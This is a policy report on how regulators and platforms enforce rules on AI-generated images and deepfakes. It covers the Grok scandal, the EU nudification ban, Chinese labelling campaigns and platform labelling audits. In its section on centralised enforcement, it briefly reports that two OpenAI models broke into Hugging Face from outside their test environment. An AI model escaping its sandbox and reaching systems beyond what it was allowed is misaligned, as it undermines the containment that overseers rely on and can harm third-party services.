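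Ofcom also couldn't investigate xAI's separate Grok service for making illegal images. The Act covers X as a place where users share content, but on 3 February Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornographic material.

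### The Commission's case and the others

The European Commission opened its case under the DSA on day 26. The main issue is whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok before adding it (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before adding Grok.

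According to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission used the DSA because it had no direct way to act against an AI system, as the relevant parts of the AI Act didn't apply yet. The Commission also saw no need for immediate measures, because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, notes that the Commission could still impose measures if X didn't change, or accept commitments from X if it did.

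On 3 December, 311 days after the case opened, Vergnolle still described it as undecided. Vergnolle argues that the DSA should have prevented the scandal. X had published three annual risk reports. None mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If X had tested the editing feature against its DSA duties before launch, it might have needed only an afternoon to find the problem that users found over Christmas. The law already contained that safeguard, but its use depended on X deciding to apply it to Grok.

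Data protection authorities opened cases too. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how authorities began to treat the pictures as possible unlawful use of personal data as well as harmful content. This helps with jurisdiction because data protection law can apply to making an image, not just publishing it.

| Authority | First step | Days after 31 December | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
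| French ministers and Paris prosecutors | Ministers report Grok to prosecutors | 2 | Police searched X's offices on 3 February, and Musk missed a hearing on 20 April; investigation continuing |
| India's IT ministry | Order to X | 2 | X had 72 hours to report |
| Ofcom | Contacts X, then opens a case on day 12 | 5 | Open and narrowed on 14 October |
| Italy's data protection authority | Public warning | 8 | Warning of possible serious violations |
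| Japan's Cabinet Office | Summons X's subsidiary | 9 | No reply after a week |
| Indonesia | Block | 10 | Access restored on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Block | 11 | Access restored on 23 January |
| California's attorney general | Investigation | 14 | Under investigation |
| The Philippines | Block | 16 | Access restored on 21 January |
| European Commission | DSA case | 26 | Undecided on 3 December |
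| UK data protection authority | Investigations into X and xAI | 34 | Under investigation in May |
| Irish data protection authority | Inquiry into X | 48 | Under investigation in May |

Canada's Privacy Commissioner found on 11 June, day 162, that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. Irish police were pursuing individual users and had 244 investigations by early March, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material. Victims have also gone to court, including three Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI in March and the British MP Jess Asato, who sued in June.

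### A new ban, 336 days later

The scandal also led the EU to write a new rule. Năstase's *Nudification blocks* (2026) reported that by 23 January Brussels was considering whether to make sexual deepfakes a prohibited practice under the AI Act. According to Euronews, legislators agreed on a ban on 7 May, 104 days later. China took 181 days to move from the published draft of its labelling measures to the final text. The EU moved quickly partly because it could add the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which was already going through Parliament. Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) noted that both institutions also had a self-imposed deadline, as they wanted to adopt the package by 2 August.

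The ban began to apply on 2 December, 209 days after the deal and 336 days after the New Year's wave. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system in the EU that generates sexually explicit or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. That day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such tools from spreading.

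NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still online when researchers at the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked them that afternoon. Only one, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline. The ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. One afternoon is too short a period to judge enforcement, but the operators had known about the ban for almost seven months.

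The ban may not cover everything Grok produced. According to Faisal, it applies to realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis, which may fall outside that description. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban works, but it is collecting comments on them until 8 January 2027.

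Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are better than enforcing the old ones vigorously. The objection is a good one for X, because the DSA already applied and a decision under it could have come sooner than the ban. It is weaker for small websites, which the DSA's rules for very large platforms don't cover. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued that removing content "after the harm is done" isn't enough. A ban on the tool is the only one of these measures that aims to prevent the picture from being made.

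### Removal within hours

Some laws give platforms a fixed deadline so that victims don't have to wait for an investigation. The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that the person didn't consent.

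India's deadlines are much shorter. Under the amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026, a platform has three hours to comply with a removal order from a court or the government, down from 36 hours. If a person complains about an intimate image of themselves, the platform has two hours, down from 24.

For a single picture, either removal deadline is far better than anything the Grok investigations offered, but deadlines are less useful against a tool that makes pictures in bulk. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok's users could have made about 320,000 more before the American deadline for the first request passed. The victim also has to find and report each picture, and a removal deadline doesn't require the AI service to stop making new ones.

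### What speed costs in mistakes

Short deadlines change who makes the decision. Suppose a platform receives 600 complaints at once, and a trained reviewer needs ten minutes to read each one, look at the picture and check who is shown, for a total of 100 hours of work. A platform with 48 hours to finish needs two or three people working around the clock, while one with two hours needs 50 people ready to start immediately. Few platforms will keep 50 reviewers on standby, so most would presumably either let software decide or remove everything reported.

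The American law makes the second option attractive to platforms. It protects them from liability when they remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, but penalises them for failing to remove what they should. It also gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest the removal. This trade-off may well be right for real intimate images, because wrongly deleting a post usually does less damage than leaving a nude picture online for a week. It would be much worse for political satire or news footage, and India's three-hour deadline for government orders covers much more than intimate images.

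National blocks on Grok, which lasted between five and 22 days, cut off everyone who used it for homework or programming, along with those who used it to abuse others. Switching off the editing feature would have been far more precise, but only X and xAI could do that.

### Authority or access to the chokepoint

The Grok dates don't fit a simple ranking of central, federated and voluntary control. Ofcom, a single national regulator, had not reached a provisional decision after 275 days. The Commission shares power with national authorities in much of its other work, but it had sole charge of its case against X and was no faster. X did not switch the feature off on the first day, although it could have.

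The authorities that acted faster had the power to block the service directly. Indonesia's ministry could do so without first proving that X had broken a duty. Ofcom must ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, and only in the most serious cases. X was best placed to act, because a change to Grok takes effect in every country at once, but it lacked a strong enough reason until governments and the public gave it one.

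China didn't take part in this test because it already blocks X. If a Chinese service had produced the same pictures, the CAC could probably have had the feature switched off within a day or two, since it can give orders at every chokepoint. That speed is an advantage in an emergency, and it comes mainly from the CAC's access to those chokepoints. A country could give its regulator a narrower power, such as suspending one feature of an AI service for a week, with a court reviewing the order afterwards.

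The EU's Digital Services Act already lets the Commission order interim measures against very large platforms in urgent cases, if the evidence points to a violation and users face serious damage. In January 2026 the Commission had this power over X and decided not to use it.

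## Who can punish violations, and what has been done so far

The Commission's unused power over X is one example of a wider gap between the penalties laws allow and those authorities impose. The EU can fine a company far more than China can for breaking AI content rules, but no authority appears to have announced a case under Article 50 in its first four months. China has acted against thousands of AI products and tens of thousands of accounts, usually without announcing a fine.

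### The largest penalties on paper

China's 2025 labelling measures set no fine of their own. Article 13, in a second translation (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), only refers the authorities to penalties in other laws. Any punishment for a missing label therefore has to come from another law, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

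Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised several fines under China's Cybersecurity Law. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), an ordinary internet company can now be fined up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000), up from 100,000 yuan, if it neglects its security duties and the results are grave, such as a large data leak. CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment* describes another fine of up to 2 million yuan for failing to stop the spread of prohibited information, if the company refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious. The people directly responsible can be fined up to 200,000 yuan each. In severe cases, authorities can also shut down the app, as HSF Kramer notes.

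None of these figures is clearly the maximum penalty for a missing label. A fake earthquake video may well count as prohibited information, but an unlabelled AI picture of a cat probably doesn't.

Chinese regulators also have stronger tools than fines. Article 21 of the 2022 deep-synthesis provisions, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries, requires companies to give inspectors technical help and data. If regulators find a serious information-security risk, they can make a company stop registering new users or suspend other services.

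The maximum EU fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). For a company with annual sales of 100 billion yuan, 2 million yuan is about ten minutes of sales, while 3% is about 11 days.

Either the AI Office or a national authority investigates, depending on who built the system and who uses it. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities can monitor AI systems remotely, demand documents, data sets and source code, and order corrections. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority.

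### China's first labelling cases

On 25 November 2025, 85 days after its measures took effect, the CAC announced warnings, orders to correct faults and app-store removals for labelling failures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

A larger action followed in February. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) called it the first major one the regulator had disclosed under the labelling rules. It covered 13,421 accounts and more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode (2026). Some of the accounts had made up stories, impersonated public figures or invented incidents with AI. Many such posts might have broken other Chinese rules even with a label, so it's hard to tell how much the missing label mattered.

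At about the same time, Rednote promised to improve its detection, add missing labels itself and limit the reach of AI posts their creators hadn't labelled, as TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports. A researcher still found many unlabelled AI videos there that month, according to OCPL.

The best-known case against a large company came on 28 April and involved three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying (CapCut), the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina), and Maoxiang, an app for creating and chatting with AI characters. Local offices summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the faults, issued warnings and penalised the responsible staff, according to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026). The report mentions no fine on the company. Reuters noted that the regulator announced the penalties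 "without giving details", so outsiders don't know how severely the staff were punished.

### What the campaign figures count

China's largest enforcement figures come from campaigns, in which regulators and platforms concentrate on a set of problems for weeks or months. Most of these figures cover much more than missing AI labels, although people often quote them as counts of missing labels.

OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written summary, attributes all 98,000 removals to AI content without proper labels. MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) covers what was probably the same action, but reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China also objected to accounts that gave no source for news about public affairs or didn't disclose that a story was fiction.

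The figures in Yicai Global (2026) cover fake, misleading and hard-to-verify short videos in general. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China published the results of a separate drive on short-video labels, and it did not mention AI in any of the cases it described. The cases were staged or invented scenes, such as a single father taking his child along on food deliveries.

A campaign against AI misuse began in April. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that the first phase dealt with missing labels, unfiled models, weak safety filters and "data poisoning", the planting of bad data to distort what AI systems produce. The second phase was mainly about harmful content, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

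| Period in 2026 | Items removed | Accounts penalised | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in February | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Unlabelled AI content, including fabricated stories and impersonation |
| January to mid-May | Over 520,000 | Over 68,000 | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos |
| May to early July | Over 241,000 | Over 21,000 | Short videos that broke any labelling rule, including the one on staged scenes |
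| April to early July, AI campaign | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Unfiled models, weak filters, data poisoning and missing labels |
| AI campaign's second phase, to early September | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | AI-made falsehoods, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors |

The first phase of the AI campaign also led to action against more than 14,000 AI products, and the second to action against more than 2,400 websites and apps. Several of the periods overlap, so adding the rows could count the same account twice. Only the February figures are mainly about unlabelled AI content.

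### Enforcement by campaign

The national office starts a campaign by listing problems, and provincial offices turn the list into instructions for the companies in their area. Platforms then search their own services, delete posts, close accounts and publish notices of what they did. At the end of a phase, the CAC announces the totals, describes some of the offenders and often names the next set of problems.

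This method can reach several chokepoints at once. During the first phase of the AI campaign, Huawei's app store added a special check on filing and labels. By September, the stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo were also spot-checking apps already on sale, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). These checks go beyond the document check that the labelling measures require.

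Provincial offices can adapt a campaign to local companies. In the second phase, Beijing's office focused on helping platforms recognise new variants of banned content, while Zhejiang's advised large platforms individually on compliance.

Campaigns tend to measure success by how much platforms delete, so a platform that removes a million posts looks successful even if many of them needed only a label. The short-video drive was better in this respect, because platforms corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times, roughly five times for every video they removed.

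Campaigns also reach only a small part of the AI content people make. China produced more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). At that rate, the country would take about two and a half hours to produce as many clips as there were items removed in the February action, and those items probably included text and pictures too.

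OCPL therefore treats the campaigns mainly as deterrence. Regulators may tolerate limited evasion, and each new campaign reminds companies that regulators are watching. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but companies can't know in advance how much evasion is too much.

Some campaigns are also easy for offenders, such as people selling fake videos, to wait out. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in February the regulator announced a month of inspections around the Spring Festival holiday, with AI misuse among the targets.

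### Do warnings deter large firms?

A warning costs a company of ByteDance's size almost nothing directly. It may still worry the company, because ByteDance has to satisfy the CAC before launching a new public AI service, and the CAC can have existing ones removed from app stores. Penalties on individual staff may also make managers more careful than a company fine would.

There is little public evidence of what changed after April. In September the CAC credited several AI services, including ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, with improving their compliance with the labelling rules, Xinhua reported. But this is the regulator's own account, and Doubao wasn't one of the three products in the April case. A count of correctly labelled Jimeng videos before and after the warning would be much better evidence.

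The warning may also have been only a first step. According to 新华网, the CAC said in describing the AI campaign's second phase that AI services and apps that refused to correct violations would face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. That threat will deter ByteDance only if its managers believe the CAC would remove Jianying over labeling violations. The threat is much more credible for a small app with few users.

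### When the platform punishes the wrong person

Platforms impose many of these penalties on people who post content. Mistakes are likely because platforms often rely on classifiers. A user surnamed Tang posted an original text, which a platform's algorithm judged to be unlabelled AI writing. The platform hid the text and barred Tang from posting. When Tang sued, the platform argued that its detection method was a technical secret that it didn't have to explain.

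The Beijing Internet Court rejected this argument, as *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章* (费, 2026) reported in November. The court accepted that the platform could check for AI content but said it needed a reasonable basis to punish anyone. The court also found it unrealistic to demand drafts from someone who had written the text on the spot. Because the platform controlled the algorithm, it had to reasonably explain the result. The court ordered the platform to make the text visible again and delete the violation from Tang's record.

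The same court accepted 6,909 disputes over platforms' penalties in the first ten months of 2026, up from 311 in all of 2024. Most probably had nothing to do with AI, since the total includes disputes over online shops and livestreams. Still, Tang's case gives platforms a reason not to punish users on a classifier's result alone. It may also make them slower to act against real deepfakes when a classifier is their only evidence.

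### Which EU countries are ready to enforce

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the two kinds of authority that the AI Act requires. By 17 June 2026, nine had appointed both and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had appointed neither, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Of the other 12, some had appointed one, while others had only drafted a law or announced their plans.

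These figures somewhat overstate the problem for labelling, because one of the two kinds of authority, the notifying authority, has no part in checking deepfakes. It approves the organisations that assess certain high-risk AI systems. Spain is in the middle group because it hadn't settled on a notifying authority, although it had set up an AI supervisory agency in 2023. But France and Germany, also in the middle group, still needed to pass laws before their chosen authorities could start work.

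Marcelin (2026) noted in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries in March. A stored copy of the list marks three of those entries as awaiting a final national decision. In August 高 still described national preparations as lagging. The Commission can open formal infringement procedures against late countries, but that wouldn't give them trained inspectors.

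The delay matters most for deployers. Advertisers have the same legal duty to label deepfakes in Croatia as in Italy, but in June Italy had an authority to investigate violations and Croatia didn't. A big AI lab can't benefit from this gap in the same way, because the AI Office directly supervises the lab's own chatbot.

The apparent lack of Article 50 cases isn't yet a sign of weak enforcement. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and four months is a short time for an investigation in which the company has a right to respond.

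### The €120 million fine on X

The Commission's fine on X shows what enforcement at EU level can achieve, although it did not concern AI labels. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, that its advertising archive was unreliable, and that the company obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

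The finding about researchers matters because without access to a platform's data, outsiders can hardly check whether the platform labels AI content consistently or reduces the reach of some posts more than others.

Unlike the CAC's announcement about ByteDance, the decision stated the fine and identified each violation. X had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deceptive use of its checkmark, and 90 to submit a plan to address the other two violations. It could face further financial penalties if it didn't comply.

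But the decision came in December 2025, two years after the Commission opened its wider investigation, and other parts of that investigation were still open in January 2026. The fine also doesn't seem to have made X more cautious. Later in December 2025, X rolled out the picture editing that led to the Grok scandal.

### Sanctions within industry schemes

In a voluntary scheme, the strongest sanction is usually exclusion. If C2PA removed an image generator from its list of conforming products and the generator lost its certificate, verification software could mark its new signatures as untrusted, but the company could still sell the generator. Exclusion would hurt a camera maker that sells proof of authenticity to news agencies, but the maker of a cheap image app might lose nothing, because its customers don't check signatures.

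The White House commitments of 2023 and the Munich accord of 2024 lack even this sanction. A company that breaks such a pledge mainly risks bad publicity, although it may also break consumer law if it misleads customers about a product.

Companies have more power to punish app developers and users than industry schemes have to punish member companies. Apple and Google can remove a nudify app from sale, and platforms can close accounts in very large numbers. According to OCPL, Rednote dealt with over a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. By comparison, the second phase of the CAC's campaign led to action against about 49,000 accounts across many platforms.

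These totals are not directly comparable, since automated accounts are probably easier to find than single unlabelled pictures. But they show how much a platform can do when enforcement serves its business, as it does when the platform markets itself on human connection.

### Does one regulator enforce better?

The case for a single regulator rests mainly on China's record. The CAC could involve AI services, platforms and app stores in one campaign, and it didn't have to wait for 27 EU countries to choose authorities. It announced penalties against apps, account holders and ByteDance within eight months of the labelling measures taking effect.

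However, differences within the EU suggest that the number of authorities matters less than whether a government has set them up. Cyprus gave both required roles to one commissioner, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies to supervise the market and Finland divided the work among several. All three were ready by June 2026, but Belgium, which expected to have one main supervisor, still hadn't appointed it.

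The AI Act requires countries to give their authorities enough money and technical staff, but the Future of Life Institute's count shows only whether a country has appointed those authorities, not whether they can enforce the rules well. An office with two lawyers and nobody who can test a watermark would count as much as a well-staffed one.

China's record also shows how much enforcement depends on a regulator's choices. The CAC has the same legal powers over ByteDance as over a small app, and it is known to have responded to the three ByteDance products with warnings, orders and penalties on staff. It may have judged these enough to correct the faults, or it may have been reluctant to harm one of China's most successful technology companies. The public record doesn't show which.

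Centralisation hasn't guaranteed strong enforcement in Europe either. The Commission alone handles the DSA cases against X, yet it took two years to reach its first decision. In August 2026 it also gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models. A month earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

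## How much AI-made content is labelled in practice

Researchers have two ways to measure how much of the AI content people see is labelled, which counts of penalties and deleted posts don't show. They can collect posts, decide which ones AI made and check those for labels, or they can upload their own AI files and see what the platform does. Collecting posts captures what viewers see, but it relies on the researchers' ability to recognise AI content. When researchers upload their own files, they know AI made them. But they don't try to hide the files' origin, so platforms probably do better in these tests than they would against someone determined to hide it.

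Rijsbosch and colleagues used both methods on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026, in the fullest audit so far.

### What a search turns up

At the end of August they opened fresh accounts and searched each platform for 20 keywords. Fifteen covered subjects on which a convincing fake could harm the public, such as "war", "trump", "migrants" and "storm". The other five were about AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". After removing duplicates and old posts, they had 10,722 posts containing an image or a video.

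Software could read the labels on all these posts, but it couldn't identify which posts needed one, so three of the researchers examined 500 posts by eye, 125 from each platform. Of the 500, 400 came from the risk searches and 100 from the AI searches. They applied the European Commission's four conditions for a deepfake and judged each post as someone with little digital experience would, after watching it once at normal speed. At least two people coded every post. They agreed in about 85% of cases on whether it was a deepfake, and settled the rest by discussion.

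Of the 75 deepfakes found, 43 came from the risk searches, and only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried a label from the platform's own labelling system. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20% to 47%, but the true share for posts found this way is unlikely to be a large majority. Labelling rates for AI content and deepfakes in the risk searches ranged from 20% to 50% by platform, with too few posts behind each figure to rank the platforms.

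The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers found invented war footage, many fake scenes with politicians, and fake segments hidden inside longer compilations.

Posts found through the AI searches were labelled much more often. Across both kinds of search, 58% of the posts made with AI or other 3D-rendering tools had either a platform label or a visible notice in the picture. The overall figure is higher largely because people who tag a video "madewithai" aren't trying to deceive anyone, so they are probably more willing to declare that they used AI and less likely to remove the video's marks. The 33% figure is therefore more useful to someone worried about deception.

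Notices inside the picture added little to other labelling. Of the 141 posts made with AI or 3D tools, 31 had one, but 14 of these notices were only a small Gemini logo in the corner. Most of the 31 posts also had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption.

For the full set of 10,722 posts, the researchers could count labels but not the AI content that lacked them.

| Platform | Risk-search posts with an AI label | AI-search posts with an AI label | Labels visible without opening the description |
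|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% |

The first two columns are shares of all posts, including ordinary camera footage, so they don't measure how much of the AI content is labelled. X's 1% could mean that X labels very little AI content or that searches there returned less of it. The last column matters because people who scroll past a post without opening its description won't see a label placed there.

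Platforms can also remove or restrict a deepfake, but they rarely seem to have done so here. Two to four weeks after the collection, four of the deepfakes had disappeared, three from TikTok and one from Instagram. X had age-restricted four others, all of them sexual.

Rijsbosch and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates for whole platforms. The keywords influenced what the platforms recommended, and the posts came from a few days in one summer. They also counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing ones. They didn't try to decide whether any platform had broken the law, since they couldn't see its internal systems and the DSA lets platforms choose which measures to take.

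### What happens to a file that carries a mark

On 21 September the same researchers asked ten AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, so there were 17 files in total. The researchers posted them from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later.

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
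| YouTube (video only) | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

One file more or less would move Instagram's share by six percentage points, so only the larger differences mean much.

Missing marks explain few of the failures to label. All the files carried a machine-readable mark of AI origin except the two from Luma, which had only a visible logo. Of the 23 uploads that got no label, 18 had a machine-readable mark when they reached the platform, which either didn't read it or didn't act on it.

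The results for individual tools suggest that each platform recognises some marks and not others. All seven uploads from Google's Gemini were labelled. Instagram and X labelled OpenAI's picture and video, TikTok labelled neither, and YouTube did not label the video. X labelled everything from Grok and nothing from CapCut or Adobe, although files from all three carried signed C2PA records. YouTube labelled Luma's video, which had no machine-readable mark. It may have used the detection system it introduced in May, but it has published few details about that system.

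The test also covered China's embedded mark, because files from two of the tools, Kling and HappyHorse, carried an "AIGC" field with the value 1, as the Chinese national standard prescribes. A common format is of little use unless platforms check for it, and the four platforms labelled these files in only 4 of 11 uploads.

The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original marks had been lost, and only TikTok consistently replaced them with its own, by writing its AI label into the file's metadata and a C2PA record. YouTube did this for some files. A labelled video downloaded from Instagram and posted elsewhere will therefore usually carry little information that the next platform could use to identify it as AI-made.

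### What has improved since 2025

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. The hashtags covered ordinary subjects such as health, history and the pope. About a quarter of TikTok's results contained AI imagery, and over 80% of the AI imagery looked photographic.

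On TikTok, 58% of the AI content had no label on 16 June and 41% had none ten days later. Because the share changed so much in ten days, it would be risky to rely on any single snapshot. On Instagram, 3 of 13 AI posts had a label. According to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 17% of videos that mixed AI and real footage were labelled, compared with 53% of wholly artificial ones. Mixed videos may well be more misleading, since the real footage makes the rest more believable.

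TikTok's "about half" in 2025 and 33% in 2026 don't show that labelling got worse, because the two studies measured different things. Stanusch and colleagues counted a hashtag or a line in the caption as a label, while Rijsbosch and colleagues counted only the platform's own labels. The 2025 figure also covers all AI imagery, including obvious jokes, and the 33% covers only deepfakes on risky subjects.

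The clearest improvement is that platforms now apparently add most of the labels themselves, so labelling depends less on creators' honesty. In June 2025, creators had added all but one of the labels on TikTok's AI videos. In the 2026 audit, creators had added 37% of the labels on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram.

In the autumn of 2025 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested labelling by publishing 516 posts of AI-made content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

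Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 67% each. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn. The September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues included tools from the same three companies, so the results can be roughly compared on three platforms.

| Platform | March 2026 | September 2026, same three companies' tools |
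|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 5 of 5 |
| TikTok | About a third | 3 of 5 |
| YouTube | About half | 1 of 2 |

Instagram's change is too large to be chance, even with five files, although the two teams may have used different models and upload methods. The figures for TikTok and YouTube are too small to show anything. Stanusch and colleagues also reported that Instagram's AI labels didn't appear at all for people using the website, which Instagram has since fixed.

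### China has many counts but no rate

No one appears to have published a comparable audit of Chinese platforms. There are official totals, reporters' spot checks and an OCPL account of how the rules were working in mid-2026.

Beijing's internet regulator reported the largest total. On the first anniversary of the labelling measures, it said that 68 large companies had labelled 597 billion items when generating them and more than 800 million when distributing them, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). AI services therefore labelled roughly 750 items for each one that platforms labelled. People presumably never post most chatbot answers and rejected pictures, so the gap doesn't mean that platforms missed the rest. Like the national total, the city's figures don't show how many AI items people posted without a label.

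Local totals are also hard to use. Xiong's *The Label Mandate* reports that Zhejiang province intercepted over 25 million items of non-compliant content, while Weibo, a platform with a national audience, removed about 4,800. The gap is so large that the two were almost certainly counting different things.

OCPL compares the 960,000 items that one CAC campaign cleared in two months with the more than 130 million videos that people in China upload each day. At that rate, they upload about 7.8 billion videos in 60 days, or roughly 8,000 for every item the campaign cleared.

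These figures don't give a compliance rate. The 960,000 items included other kinds of problem content as well as unlabelled AI content, and they may not all have been videos. Most of the 7.8 billion videos were presumably ordinary recordings that needed no AI label. The 960,000 could also be nearly all the violations or a tiny fraction of them, so the count is compatible with most people obeying the rule or most people ignoring it. Measuring compliance would require taking a random sample of posts, working out which ones AI made, and counting how many of those were labelled.

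In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China told video platforms to make everyone who posts a short video choose one of six tags, including "contains AI-generated content" and "no label needed". Reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV then tested 12 platforms that had piloted the system. Ten made them choose a tag, but JD and Baidu's Baijiahao let them publish without choosing one. Users are less likely to forget the label when they have to choose a tag, but a dishonest user can still choose "no label needed".

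In September, reporters sampled AI micro-dramas (series of very short episodes) and found that most carried an AI label but some didn't, according to 新浪财经's *记者调查：部分AI微短剧仍未标注AI* (2026). The article gives no numbers.

### What Chinese companies and users do

OCPL found that the AI services label their output, but in ways that suit their business. ByteDance takes two approaches in China. Its Dreamina service charges for copies without the visible label, while its short-video service Dramart explains the legal rules to users who want such copies.

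Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove labels from AI-made content, and free programs do the same. Some AI companies offer "watermark removal" features that work on the labels they put on their own pictures.

Once the marks are gone, platforms have to rely on their own detection. In early June, after another campaign had begun, OCPL still found many videos on Rednote and WeChat that were clearly AI-made and had no label. This finding comes from one person's browsing, so it can't show what share of videos lacked labels, but it does show that unlabelled videos were still easy to find after repeated campaigns.

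Part of the difficulty is technical. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors recognised 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered. Detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from an AI model that is new to them. Xiong reports that Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform, has one internal team look for ways to evade its detection while another improves it. According to Xinhua, large platforms have also expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices. There are no published error rates for Douyin's detection or for the databases.

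### Where the chain breaks

A label can fail to reach the viewer because the AI service didn't mark the file, because the mark got lost or the platform couldn't read it, or because the platform recognised the content but didn't show a clear notice. The evidence suggests that labels fail at somewhat different steps in each system.

| | At generation | At hand-off | On the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
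| China | Users can pay to avoid the visible label | Screenshots and editing remove the metadata | Detection misses AI videos and flags human work |
| EU | 15 of 17 test files carried a mark | 18 of the 23 unlabelled uploads had a mark | Some labels appear only in the description |
| Voluntary schemes | Meta's tools left out C2PA records in March | Platforms look for different kinds of metadata | Google and Meta missed their own tools' output in 2025 |

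The hand-off from AI company to platform is the weakest point in the Western tests, and the March results help to explain why. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, compared how AI companies marked their content with what each platform seemed to read. Meta put its AI notice in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put theirs in a C2PA record. Instagram read the ordinary field and apparently ignored C2PA. LinkedIn did the opposite, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest looked for both but could read only OpenAI's simpler C2PA records, not Google's.

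Every company in this example could truthfully say that it supported AI labelling. IPTC suggests that AI companies write the notice in both places. This would take little effort and wouldn't require any platform to change its software.

China largely avoided this problem by prescribing one field for everyone, so its weak point is detecting AI-made content once the field has been removed. According to OCPL, the EU's Code of Practice discusses error rates and false alarms, but like China's rules it sets no minimum for detection.

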